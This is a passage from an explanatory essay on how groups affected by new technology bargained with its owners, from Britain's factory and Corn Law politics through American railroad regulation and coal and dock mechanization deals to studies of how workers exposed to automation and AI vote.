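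Many Tories also sincerely disliked what the mills did to children and families. Lord Ashley, a Tory, led the campaign in Parliament for years. An 1833 law restricted children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. The 1847 act set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers, and campaigners expected men's hours to fall too, because the men couldn't run the mills alone. Parliament passed it a year after manufacturers won the fight over grain tariffs, and some landowners probably welcomed the chance to retaliate.

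A few mill owners sided with the workers. John Fielden, who steered the 1847 act through the Commons, owned cotton mills. As early as 1818, according to Hansard, seven Stockport manufacturers and thirteen clergymen petitioned for a law on factory hours. Sir Robert Peel, who had opposed the weavers' minimum wage, presented their petition. An owner who shortened the day alone could lose business to rivals who didn't, but a law would bind them all. Leading AI labs gave a similar reason in 2026 when they asked for a slowdown that they couldn't arrange by themselves.

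Workers asked for different laws depending on how machines affected them. An 1845 newspaper report in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, a digital archive, describes petitions to Parliament. Factory workers near Chorley wanted a ten-hour day, while the sawyers of Rochdale, who cut timber by hand, wanted a tax on steam sawmills.

### The price of bread

The Corn Laws were tariffs that kept foreign grain expensive, which kept landowners' rents high. Manufacturers wanted to abolish them because cheaper bread would make it easier to hold wages down, and because foreigners who sold grain to Britain could buy British cloth. Many workers wanted cheaper bread too, although the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, suspected that employers would then cut wages.

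The House of Commons voted to repeal the Corn Laws in May 1846, by 327 to 229. The Conservative prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, was the son of the Peel who had opposed the weavers. By one estimate, landowners held about 80% of the seats, so nearly 200 of the votes for repeal must have come from them.

*Specific Factors, Capital Markets, Portfolio Diversification, and Free Trade* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 1991) argues that many landowners had less to lose by then because they had invested in railways, mines and industry. Railway companies also often paid landowners about twice the market price for their land. In the paper's samples of death-duty records, the share of people who left stocks rose from 3.7% in 1830 to 12.5% in 1850.

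She then scored each district from −1, if all its wealth or income came from land, to +1, if all of it came from stocks or industry. MPs from districts with higher scores were more likely to vote for repeal, even after she allowed for party and the district's type of economy. The MPs' own investments mattered less than their constituents' investments.

Her evidence has gaps. The scores she used for the 1846 votes came from 1850 and 1856, after repeal, and her results were inconsistent when she looked at how much each district had changed. Investments also can't be the whole explanation. According to Blackwell's synopsis of her later book on repeal, only a third of Conservative MPs supported it, and Peel's government fell within a month. Other historians doubt that manufacturers were united. Mises Daily, a free-market website, quotes the political scientist Michael Lusztig, who finds "little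 to suggest overwhelming business support" for the campaign against the Corn Laws.

Peel also made repeal easier to accept by phasing the tariffs out over three years and offering farmers loans to drain their land. Only 78 MPs voted for immediate repeal.

### Class against class, or industry against industry

The political scientist Ronald Rogowski explained conflicts over trade as contests between the owners of land, labor and capital. Michael Hiscox later argued that whether these conflicts run between classes or between industries depends on how easily people and capital can move from one industry to another.

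Suppose a weaver could switch to any other trade at the same pay, and his employer could sell the looms and buy a coal mine. The weaver would care about wages in general and the employer about profits in general, and neither would care much about the price of cloth. Workers would therefore tend to oppose owners. If both were stuck in weaving, both their incomes would depend on the price of cloth, and they might petition together for help at other industries' expense.

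This may explain why some masters backed the weavers in 1808 and 1811 and why the alliance faded. Maxwell told the Commons that by 1835 small masters were taking their capital out of the country. The weavers had nowhere to go. Landowners couldn't move their land, but they could invest the rent elsewhere, and those who did had less reason to support farmers who couldn't do the same.

In the AI industry, Samsung's chip workers resemble the people who were stuck in one industry, because their skills and their employer's factories are both tied to chips. If office workers lose their jobs to AI and crowd into other occupations, the loss would spread to workers in general, making class conflict more likely.

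### Rulers who fear losing power

Rulers sometimes block new technology themselves. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) describes how Elizabeth I turned away William Lee, the inventor of a knitting machine, because it would put her poor subjects out of work. Two centuries later, Nottingham's knitters made their living on machines descended from Lee's. The paper also quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that few societies have left the adoption of technology entirely to competing firms.

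Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that such rulers usually fear for their power more than for their income. A ruler who was sure of staying in office would welcome the new wealth because he could tax it, but one who might be overthrown by the people it enriches or stirs up has reason to refuse. They expect the most resistance from rulers who are neither secure in power nor under strong pressure from competitors, since falling behind is more dangerous when competition is strong. In the early nineteenth century the emperors of Russia and Austria held back railways and factories. British landowners had less to fear, because they kept most of the seats in Parliament even after the electoral reform of 1832.

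A government that sees AI owners as rivals could therefore obstruct them, even if it cares little about lost jobs. Competition between countries discourages this, because a government that blocks AI at home has to consider what a foreign rival will do with it.

### Losers with a vote

Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832. Caprettini and Voth cite research that the Swing riots helped bring about political reform, but the 1832 Reform Act gave the vote mainly to the middle class. The weavers and farm workers could petition, riot or hope for sympathy, but Parliament could refuse them without risking many seats.

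Most people who lose work to AI in democracies today can vote and legally join a union, but their losses may be harder to see. A weaver knew which machine was taking his trade, whereas a graduate who never gets an interview can't be sure that AI is the reason. The people who lose out with her are also spread across the country, rather than living in the same villages as loom-breakers did.

AI owners also face no rival quite like the landowners, who held most of the seats in Parliament and drew much of their income from outside the factories. Other large companies could oppose AI owners on some questions, such as the price of AI, but many of them want AI to replace their own staff.

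Acemoglu and Johnson argue that industrial wealth was shared more widely from about 1850, when new tasks for workers, legal unions and a broader right to vote began to work together. The mills still needed many workers, so a strike could halt production. If AI owners come to need far fewer people, workers will have to rely more on the vote.

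## How did farmers, shippers and unions bargain with the owners of later technologies?

Unlike Britain's weavers, who had no votes and no way to stop the mills, American farmers who resented the railroads could vote, and American miners and dockers could stop coal or cargo from moving. All three American groups won something from the owners, but some people in each group did much better than others.

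### Farmers and shippers against the railroads

After the Civil War, private companies ran the American railroads with almost no regulation. A farmer with only one line nearby paid whatever it charged, and large shippers got rebates that he shipped too little to get. Merchants in Chicago could choose among several lines to the East Coast, which kept undercutting each other. A railroad might therefore charge more for grain from a small town than for grain from Chicago, even when the Chicago train passed through the town on its way east.

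In the 1870s the Granger movement, which began as a farmers' association, gained control of state legislatures in the West and South and used them to regulate the railroads. The Supreme Court ended much of this state regulation in the 1886 Wabash case, when it ruled that only Congress could regulate commerce between states. A few months later Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which made railroads the first industry under federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The act banned rebates and "pooling", in which rival railroads divided traffic or earnings among themselves. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a five-member board, to oversee the industry.

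Another clause, the short-haul rule, forbade a railroad to charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, unless the commission allowed an exception. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) explains why shippers disagreed about the rule. Suppose a railroad hauls 100 carloads a week from a small town at $30 each and 400 from Chicago at $20 each, for a total of $11,000. Under the rule, it might charge $25 for both. The town's farmers would save $5 a carload, the Chicago merchants would pay $5 more, and the railroad would take in $12,500 if traffic stayed the same.

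Chicago merchants would normally switch to a cheaper line. But the rival lines also served small towns, and under the rule a line that cut its Chicago rate might have to cut its small-town rates too. This made price wars more expensive, so long-haul rates could rise without a secret agreement. Small-town shippers and many railroads could gain at the expense of long-haul shippers. After 1887, short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose.

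AI customers could divide in the same way. A small firm that depends on one supplier would want a rule against overcharging captive customers, while a bank that can make suppliers compete for its business might pay more under that rule.

Gilligan and colleagues also compared share prices from 1884 to 1888 with what general market and economic conditions would predict, both around the Wabash ruling and in the commission's first months. Shares in coal companies, which they used to represent short-haul shippers, gained an extra 15.8%. Five groups of railroads gained between 2.3% and 13.1%. The railroads' gains are hard to interpret because the Wabash ruling also freed them from state laws.

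Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, doubt that shipping rates explain how Congress voted. In July 1886 the House chose a bill that was tough on railroads over a milder one by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy backed the tough bill by 57 to 4, while the rest of the House opposed it by 100 to 77. A member's general voting record, on matters such as gold and silver money, predicted his railroad votes better than the economics of his district did. Poole and Rosenthal accept that general voting records partly reflect economic interests. Still, farmers probably owed the law to both their own numbers and a wider coalition against big business.

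### Did the railroads capture their regulator?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railroads had wanted federal regulation because they couldn't make their own price agreements stick. If so, the railroads that faced the most competition should have gained the most from the Interstate Commerce Act. Gilligan and colleagues found instead that railroads with higher returns on capital gained more, and they took those higher returns as a sign of small-town monopolies.

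*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) describes a slower kind of capture. Until the First World War, farmers and shippers were the main supporters of the Interstate Commerce Commission, and railroads and the courts were its main opponents. With President Theodore Roosevelt's help, farmers and shippers won a 1906 law that let the commission set maximum rates. By the end of the war, the commission had stopped the worst abuses, so shippers lost interest, and farmers were losing political influence as cities grew. The commission still needed political support, so it turned to the railroads.

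Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general, had predicted in the 1890s that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people."

By the 1930s the railroads' main worry was trucks. In 1932 the commission reported little demand for regulating truck rates to protect shippers. Most of the demand for regulation came from railroads, which wanted minimum rates so that trucks couldn't undercut them. The commission endorsed regulation anyway, and Congress passed it in 1935 over the opposition of the main farm organizations. In 1940 Congress extended the commission's authority to ships and barges. In 1948 it let the commission exempt railroads' joint rate-setting from antitrust law.

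Much of Huntington's other evidence consists of railroad officials praising the commission, which shows that they liked it but not that its rulings favored them. Other historians think regulation hurt the railroads. Albro Martin argued that regulation from 1906 onward strangled the industry, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Both views could be right about different decades, since Huntington dates the railroads' friendship with the commission to after the war.

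The farmers' leverage was political and lasted only as long as they stayed numerous and interested. The truckers had no part in the original bargain and ended up under a regulator that their competitors, the railroads, supported. AI companies that ask for regulation may also hope for rules that burden newer rivals, although the railroads fought regulation for two decades before they supported it.

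### Coal: fewer miners at higher wages

Coal miners had more direct leverage. In early 1950 about 370,000 of them were on strike, and the United States was down to two weeks' supply of soft coal, according to Time's *Power of Persuasion*. President Truman invoked the Taft-Hartley law against the strike, and a judge ordered John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers, to temporarily drop some of his demands.

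The strike ended in March with a new contract. New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reports that miners got 70 cents more a day and that the owners' payments into the union's welfare and retirement funds rose from 20 to 30 cents per ton mined. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract* gives the daily wage that year as $14.75. Time reported that in a later contract Lewis won another $1.90 a day on top of a basic wage of $16.35, and another 10 cents a ton for the welfare fund.

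In return, the union agreed not to resist machines. David writes in the West Virginia Encyclopedia that coal was losing customers to oil, and Lewis decided to use the union's power to reorganize the industry and encourage mechanization. Lewis expected the industry to employ fewer miners at higher wages.

How the owners paid for the welfare fund made mechanization easier for the union to accept. A mine that dug 1,000 tons a day paid $300 into the fund whether it employed 200 miners or 100. Replacing miners with machines therefore didn't reduce the fund's income, and might raise it if the machines kept coal cheap enough to sell. A payment for each hour worked would have given the union's leaders more reason to defend jobs.

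About 350,000 miners lost their jobs between the Second World War and 1960, the great majority of them after the agreement. Falling demand explains only a small part of these losses. Dissent reports that output fell 20% over the decade, and a 20% cut to a workforce of 370,000 would be 74,000 jobs. Most of the other jobs were probably lost because machines let each miner dig more coal.

Owners might have bought the machines without the union's consent, so the agreement didn't necessarily cause all of these losses, but it did settle who would share in the savings. The miners who left had belonged to the same union and joined the same strikes as those who stayed, so union membership in 1950 didn't guarantee a mining job in 1960.

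### Why oil weakened the miners

Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that miners' power came from the way coal moved. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal carried from a few large coalfields along narrow routes of railways, canals and ports. Thousands of workers worked where those routes met. Miners also worked in pairs underground, far from any supervisor, and were used to making their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally.

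Miners, railway workers and dockers could together shut down a country, and Mitchell thinks this threat helped push owners and governments to accept the welfare state and votes for all. American officials planning Europe's recovery after the Second World War wanted to move the continent from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground where managers could watch them. Pipelines and pumps replaced railways and the men who shoveled coal. Tankers could change course at sea, so if a strike stopped one oilfield, the company could send oil from another. Mitchell compares coal routes to a tree, in which everything passes through the trunk, and oil routes to an electrical grid, which has ways around a blockage.

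The main objection is that oil had chokepoints too, as Mitchell's own examples show. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. They then set out for Baghdad on foot, but police trapped them at Fallujah. In Iran, a general strike across the oilfields in 1946 won concessions, after which the government tried to crush the union.

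These workers found the weak point in the system and lost because the state used force against them. Coal mine owners used force as well, but a massacre of strikers at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914 caused a political crisis for the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines. The difference in outcomes may therefore be due as much to the government as to the fuel. Mitchell doesn't claim that fuel alone decides politics, but it is hard to separate the two in his comparison because many of the big coal strikes took place in countries with elections and many of the oil strikes under colonial or authoritarian rule.

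Like oil, AI computing can often be rerouted. If a company's data center in Virginia stops working, the company can send many of its computing jobs to one in Oregon. But AI also has bottlenecks, as coal did, because advanced chips and memory come from only a few producers. That is why Samsung's workers had so much leverage in 2026.

### The ports: a price for the work rules

Dockers on the American West Coast protected themselves with work rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same goods twice. Ship owners wanted to replace these practices with machines. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a page on the San Francisco history website FoundSF, explains that Harry Bridges and other leaders of the dockers' union concluded that they could resist for only so long, so they decided to sell the rules while the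 rules were still worth something.

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* with the union in October 1960. The agreement let employers bring in machines, change how people worked and stop hiring men they didn't need, as long as they didn't overload individual workers. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all.

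The fund guaranteed each covered docker pay for a set number of hours a week if the new methods left him with less work, but not if work fell because trade was slow. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

According to FoundSF, the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund was about a seventh of that, although dockers also got higher wages and better pensions.

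The agreement also gave dockers a financial reason to avoid stoppages. The employers' payments to the dockers' fund could fall by up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, so dockers who walked out over a new machine would reduce their own fund. The MP who wanted to make knitters liable for their frames in 1812 had offered them nothing in return. During other disputes, dockers had to keep working as the employer directed until the two sides or an arbitrator settled the matter. The union also promised to help the employers persuade tax officials to treat the payments as a deductible expense.

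The guarantee covered only men already fully registered, "minus attrition", so it covered fewer people as they retired, quit or died. Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* describes a class of partly registered "B" men, who could claim ordinary union welfare but none of the agreement's benefits. Casual workers, whom employers hired for the day when they ran out of registered men, had no claim on the fund, and neither did anyone who might have become a docker later.

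Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director at the time, looked back on the plan in a 1979 book quoted in Air Freight News. He wrote that dockers accepted the machines partly because the work became easier, and that they suffered only a temporary setback. Fairley had helped negotiate the agreement, and he was describing the dockers who stayed. An assessment like his leaves out the young men whom the ports never hired, just as layoff figures leave out graduates who never get an interview.

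### Partners, outsiders and successors

The coal and port unions stopped fighting the machines once they had a share of the savings, which is roughly what Mohseni's chokepoint result predicts for a united group. The deals also gave both unions reasons to want the owners to do well, because the miners' fund depended on coal tonnage and the dockers' fund on uninterrupted work. People outside the deals, or who arrived after them, bore much of the loss. They had little leverage, and many didn't yet know they had lost anything.

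Two unions in one country are weak evidence for a general rule. Both agreements are famous because the unions were strong enough to win them, and workers who lost their jobs without an agreement left less of a record. These cases also don't show how workers would have fared if the unions had refused. Owners could have mechanized anyway and paid less for it.

The port agreement gave individual guarantees to almost every docker who was fully registered in 1960, while Lewis's agreement raised wages for the miners who still had jobs. The terms of a union's contract may therefore matter as much as whether the union controls a chokepoint.

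The railroad case fits the pattern only loosely. Farmers controlled no chokepoint, and the shippers who paid more after 1887 were those who had previously had the best choice of lines. The railroads did become partners, but with the commission and only after decades of hostility. For AI, the case is a better guide to what happens when voters win a regulator and then stop paying attention.

In both union cases, the owners still needed workers after the machines arrived. When the port agreement expired in July 1966, ships still needed dockers, so the union could bargain again. If AI let an owner do without a group of workers, those workers could be paid for their consent only once, and the money would have to last for the rest of their working lives.

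## Do people exposed to automation and AI vote by their economic interest?

The dockers and miners bargained directly with their employers, but most people whose work AI can do have no union fund and would gain little leverage by withholding their work, so their main influence is their vote. Research on robots, computers and AI suggests that workers who gain from a technology vote roughly in line with their financial interest, though some want to help those who lose. Workers who lose, or expect to, are harder to predict, and many turn to parties that campaign mainly against immigration.

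### What self-interest would predict

Economic theories of voting mostly concern redistribution, which means taxing richer people to spend the money on poorer people. In the simplest theory, voters compare their own income with the average. Suppose the average income is £35,000, and the government taxes all income at 20% and shares the money equally, so everyone gets £7,000. An insurance clerk who earns £50,000 pays £10,000 and should vote against the tax, while a care worker who earns £20,000 pays £4,000 and should vote for it.

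The clerk's calculation changes if a computer might take her job. With a one-in-five chance of earning nothing next year, she expects to pay £8,000 in tax on average and get £7,000 back, so the tax costs her only £1,000. If she did lose her job, she would still have the £7,000 to live on. Thewissen and Rueda, in *Automation and the Welfare State*, argue that people want redistribution as insurance against losing their income, and that this risk affects well-paid people's views more because they have more to lose. In surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, they found that workers in routine jobs, which follow set steps that a computer can carry out, wanted more redistribution. If AI had the same effect, office workers whose jobs it threatened would move to the left.

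### Industrial robots and the radical right

Workers threatened by robots moved away from the political center, mostly to the right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Radical-right parties, such as the League in Italy, combine nationalism with hostility to immigration.

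A person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to automation, because a man who lost an assembly job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe. Anelli and colleagues used each person's skills, demographic characteristics and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have held before robots spread. They combined those probabilities with scores for how easily machines could do each job, and then with the pace at which the person's country was installing robots.

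Suppose a man with little schooling in a car-making region would have had a 40% chance of a factory job that scores 0.8 and a 60% chance of other jobs that score 0.1. His exposure is the weighted average, 0.38. A woman with a degree might have had a 5% chance of the factory job and a 95% chance of the others, so her exposure is 0.135. If their country installs robots twice as fast, both exposures double, and so does the gap between them.

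According to Bocconi University, where the researchers work, a person at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th. This is a large effect, since average support for these parties was about 5%. In the north of France in 2002, where robots affected some people much more than others, the gap reached 6.5 points.

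Exposed workers also voted more for the radical left, but that effect was much weaker, according to *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022). Stanig told Dolan that job insecurity is one cause among many and that culture matters too. A radical-right vote does not always go against a worker's financial interest, because several of these parties now promise to protect benefits and pensions, at least for citizens they consider deserving.

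### The many winners from computers

Robots are used mostly in factories, but computers changed almost every workplace, and more people gained from them than lost. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll used data on 61,071 people between 1997 and 2017, from a British survey that follows the same people from year to year. They matched each person to the value of computers, software and communications equipment per worker in their industry.

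They then compared the same worker across the years she stayed in one industry. This rules out the explanation that ambitious or conservative people choose industries with a lot of computers. The table shows what happened when an industry's digital equipment rose by £1,000 per worker, a fairly large change.

| | University graduates | Workers with no qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly take-home pay | Up £768 | Down £312 |
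| Support for the Conservatives | Up 0.6 points | Down 0.6 points |
| Support for the governing party | Up 1.5 points | No clear change |

Workers without qualifications also moved toward the UK Independence Party, which campaigned against the European Union and immigration. That estimate is very imprecise, because these workers made up only about 4% of the sample in the years when the survey asked about the party. Support for Labour, the main party of the left, didn't clearly change in any group, although under the theory of redistribution as insurance the losers should have moved toward it.

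The graduates had two selfish reasons to change their vote. Higher pay made low taxes more attractive, which favored the Conservatives, and doing well made them more content with whoever was in office. After 2010, when the Conservatives governed, both reasons favored them. Under the earlier Labour government, the second reason favored Labour instead, and neither party clearly gained.

To test whether workers were just responding to their industry's prosperity, Gallego and colleagues looked at investment in other kinds of equipment. It had no effect on votes, so the computers themselves seem to have mattered. But the survey could follow only people who still had a job or an industry to report, so the results probably understate how people who lost out reacted.

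The effects are small for each person, but groups whose pay rose made up 61% of the sample in 2015, and a small shift among that many people can decide a close election. If AI raises pay as widely, its owners may get much of their support from contented voters who don't think about AI policy.

### Three studies of AI, three answers

Researchers have started to ask the same question about AI, and their answers conflict. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, used surveys and experiments from Western Europe and found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI tended to expect higher pay and better job prospects. They were less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. They resemble the British graduates who gained from computers.

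*The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* uses the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and voting. It distinguishes exposure, which is how much of a worker's job AI could do, from complementarity, which is how far AI would help her instead of replacing her. People in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity were less likely to support redistribution or right-wing populist parties. People in jobs with high complementarity but low exposure were more likely to support both.

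People in the latter group aren't obviously losing out, but perhaps they see others getting ahead. They might include site foremen, whose decisions someone has to take responsibility for, but whose work so far includes little that AI can do. Over the past two decades, the group's tendency to favor redistribution and populists grew stronger, while the opposite tendency among workers who are exposed to AI and helped by it grew weaker.

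A third study, *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?*, uses the same survey and covers 26 European countries. It measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the AI capabilities described in patents. By this measure, exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right. Blaming migrants for economic trouble and losing trust in politics seemed to account for the link.

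### How the same voters can give opposite results

Part of the conflict probably comes from the exposure scores, because most of them measure how much a job overlaps with AI, not whether AI helps or replaces the worker. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) reproduces a ranking that many researchers use, with education managers, psychologists and bank branch managers near the top and fitness instructors and house builders at the bottom. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Kiel Institute, 2026) lists translators and software developers among the most exposed. A school principal and a translator can therefore both count as highly exposed, though AI is much more likely to replace the translator.

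Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of unexposed workers vote for the radical right, compared with 6% of exposed workers whom AI helps and 16% of exposed workers whom it could replace. The measured link between exposure and radical-right voting would then depend on which jobs the exposure score selects.

| Exposed workers whom AI helps | Exposed workers whom AI could replace | Radical-right vote among all exposed workers | What a researcher would conclude |
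|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8% | Exposure lowers support |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | Exposure has no effect |
| 30% | 70% | 13% | Exposure raises support |

Nobody in the example changes their vote between the rows. A score based on patents and one based on human abilities may well select different jobs, so both researchers could be right about the people they measured.

Education also complicates the comparison. Most highly exposed jobs require a degree, and graduates tend to be culturally liberal and to avoid the radical right for reasons unrelated to technology. Comparing school principals with bricklayers therefore partly measures the effect of a university education. The studies cover different countries, and most of the interviews behind the patent-based result took place before ChatGPT existed, when few office workers had knowingly used AI.

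The approach that separates exposure from complementarity deserves the most weight because it addresses the biggest of these problems. Its scores are still researchers' judgments about what AI will do to a job, and workers may judge differently.

### What workers expect for themselves

Surveys can avoid relying on experts' scores by asking workers directly. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative British survey in which 10% of workers expected to be winners from AI and 24% expected to be losers. Their expectations partly matched the experts' scores, but also varied with education, gender, age and sector.

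Expected winners and losers supported redistribution about equally. If people thought only of their own income, the winners should have wanted less redistribution. But the two groups disagreed about immigration and about spending on education and training, so an election about immigration could divide them even if they agree about taxes.

Graduates who thought a robot, software or AI was likely to replace them within five years were more likely to support right-wing populists and less likely to support the left. Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* found this in a late-2022 OECD survey of people in 27 countries. Graduates' views on social policy explained only a small part of the pattern. Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian, meaning more inclined to favor strong leaders and conformity.

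This is compatible with Lall's results, even though the two seem to disagree. Two lawyers with the same exposure score may vote differently if one expects AI to raise her income and the other expects to lose his job. The first may vote for the mainstream right and the second for a populist.

But the evidence for an authoritarian reaction is mixed. *Automation and political realignment (2025)* followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant authoritarian turn among those in routine jobs. The direction of cause is also uncertain in a survey taken at one time, because someone who already distrusts the establishment may both vote for populists and expect the worst from AI.

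Inglese reduced this problem by following the same British students and graduates from 2017 to 2024. The study compared those who had chosen fields of study that turned out to be exposed to AI with those who had chosen other fields, before and after ChatGPT's release. Few of them could have predicted in 2019 which degrees a chatbot would affect.

After the release, people in more exposed fields moved slightly toward redistribution. On a five-point scale, the shift was between 0.004 and 0.026 points for each standard deviation of exposure, depending on which of three exposure scores was used. The largest shift is equivalent to about three people in a hundred moving up one point. Exposure had no detectable effect on support for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and raised support for Labour by a percentage point on only one of the three scores.

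So far, then, AI has changed graduates' votes very little. Expecting trouble is different from being unemployed, though, and the data stop in 2024.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment on how using AI affects people's politics. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Each person had to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge which of two texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

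Based on earlier research, Haslberger and colleagues expected that using ChatGPT would make people worry about their jobs and dislike AI, and therefore want more social protection. Instead, users were no more afraid of losing their jobs than non-users. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to want the government to limit it. But they were more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

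Haslberger and colleagues conclude that the users were thinking of other people. Someone who finds that ChatGPT writes a good email may feel safe herself but realize that it could replace others through no fault of their own. Political scientists call such preferences sociotropic, meaning that people judge a policy by its effect on society and not only on themselves.

Self-interest could still play a part, because a prosperous person may support benefits to avoid living among crime and poverty. The researchers came up with the sociotropic explanation after making their original predictions, so it needs a new test. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account eight months after ChatGPT's release, so the least confident workers were missing. Random assignment still makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of occupations. The experiment also shows that a person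 can want AI adopted and its gains shared.

Surveys of the general public also suggest that people worry about more than their own jobs. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) included 2,000 members of the British public, interviewed in April 2026. Seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, far more than the 24% of workers in the earlier British survey who expected to lose out themselves. (The questions and dates differ, so the comparison is rough.)

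They also worry about who gets the money. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the public, and more than half of employers, thought the gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. People can hold these opinions without knowing who is exposed. The public guessed that AI could perform or improve tasks in 35% of British jobs, about half the IMF's estimate.

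### Taxing robots or paying everyone

People who fear that AI will replace them don't necessarily ask for the help governments usually offer. The OECD repeated its survey in 2024 with more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, and for the first time asked specifically about AI tools such as ChatGPT. About 35% of people at every level of education thought AI was likely to take their jobs within five years. The figure was above 50% in South Korea and Turkey and around 20% in Austria and Estonia.

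About 60% of the people who feared replacement supported a robot tax, which charges firms for replacing workers with machines, compared with 47% of everyone else. About 55% of those who feared replacement supported a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, compared with about 50% of the rest. Just under half of each group supported unemployment benefits.

Retraining was less popular with the people it was meant for. More than 60% of those who felt safe supported it, compared with 53% of those who felt threatened. This makes sense from a threatened worker's point of view, because a course takes time now and may not lead to a job for years, if ever. People who feel safe see it as a sensible way to help others.

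A robot tax could appeal to voters who disagree about welfare. Richer people were less likely to support a basic income, but income made no difference to support for a robot tax. People who believed that many welfare recipients don't deserve their benefits opposed a basic income and favored a robot tax. Workers threatened by automation were less keen to expand benefits in countries with generous welfare states than elsewhere, but just as keen to tax robots.

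The 2026 British survey points the same way. Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* reports that 53% supported taxing companies that replace workers with AI to fund retraining. Two thirds wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development. A tax on replacing workers sets voters directly against AI owners and the firms that buy from them. But respondents gave nothing up by agreeing with the proposal, and few of them have had to choose between a robot tax and lower prices, or between parties that disagree about the tax.

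### Who gets the blame

A displaced worker's vote depends heavily on whom she blames, so losing work to AI won't always lead her to vote against AI owners' interests. If Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton, loses her clients to software, she could blame the software company, the government that allowed it, or immigrants who she thinks are taking the remaining jobs.

In earlier waves of automation, populist parties directed much of the anger at trade and migration, according to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026). This fits the European results, in which robots raised support for parties that said little about robots. It is easier to campaign against immigrants than against robots, which also make cars cheaper. Stanig also suspects that the decline of trade unions helped push workers to the right, and was collecting data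 to test this. A union can tell its members that the employer is responsible and give them a way to bargain over automation, as the dockers' union did.

In a November 2023 survey, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians to predict how adopting AI would affect a company's profits, prices, quality, hiring and wages. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort people with similar patterns of answers into four groups.

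The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI would replace workers and harm customers while companies profited. Another 33.5% thought it would make workers better at their jobs, although many of them still expected less hiring. About 17% didn't know what would happen, and 12% expected little change.

Each person could then choose up to three policies from a list of ten. Those who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to choose taxes on AI and limits on immigration. So a person can blame immigrants while still blaming technology. The optimists, however, were more likely to choose restrictions on trade.

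Beliefs about AI are linked to party choice, but the link differs by country. In the United States, people who expected replacement by AI were more likely than optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democrats, a left-wing party close to the unions. The same fear can therefore help the right in one country and the left in another. These votes came two or three years before the survey, so people may have picked up their views on AI from their party.

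Recent American data suggest that party loyalty may be starting to affect how people see AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Differences in education explained that gap, and Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI than Democrats in the same kind of job. But the share of people who feared losing their jobs to AI differed by 4.2 points between the parties, after no clear difference in 2025. If that gap widens, party messages about AI may matter more than its effect on people's pay.

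Borwein and colleagues think politicians could make AI itself a target more easily than earlier technologies, because it threatens people with more money and education, many of whom are culturally liberal and may not respond to campaigns against immigrants. But Knotz found that threatened graduates leaned toward the populist right, which is a reason to doubt that these voters would resist such campaigns.

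### Losing faith in democracy

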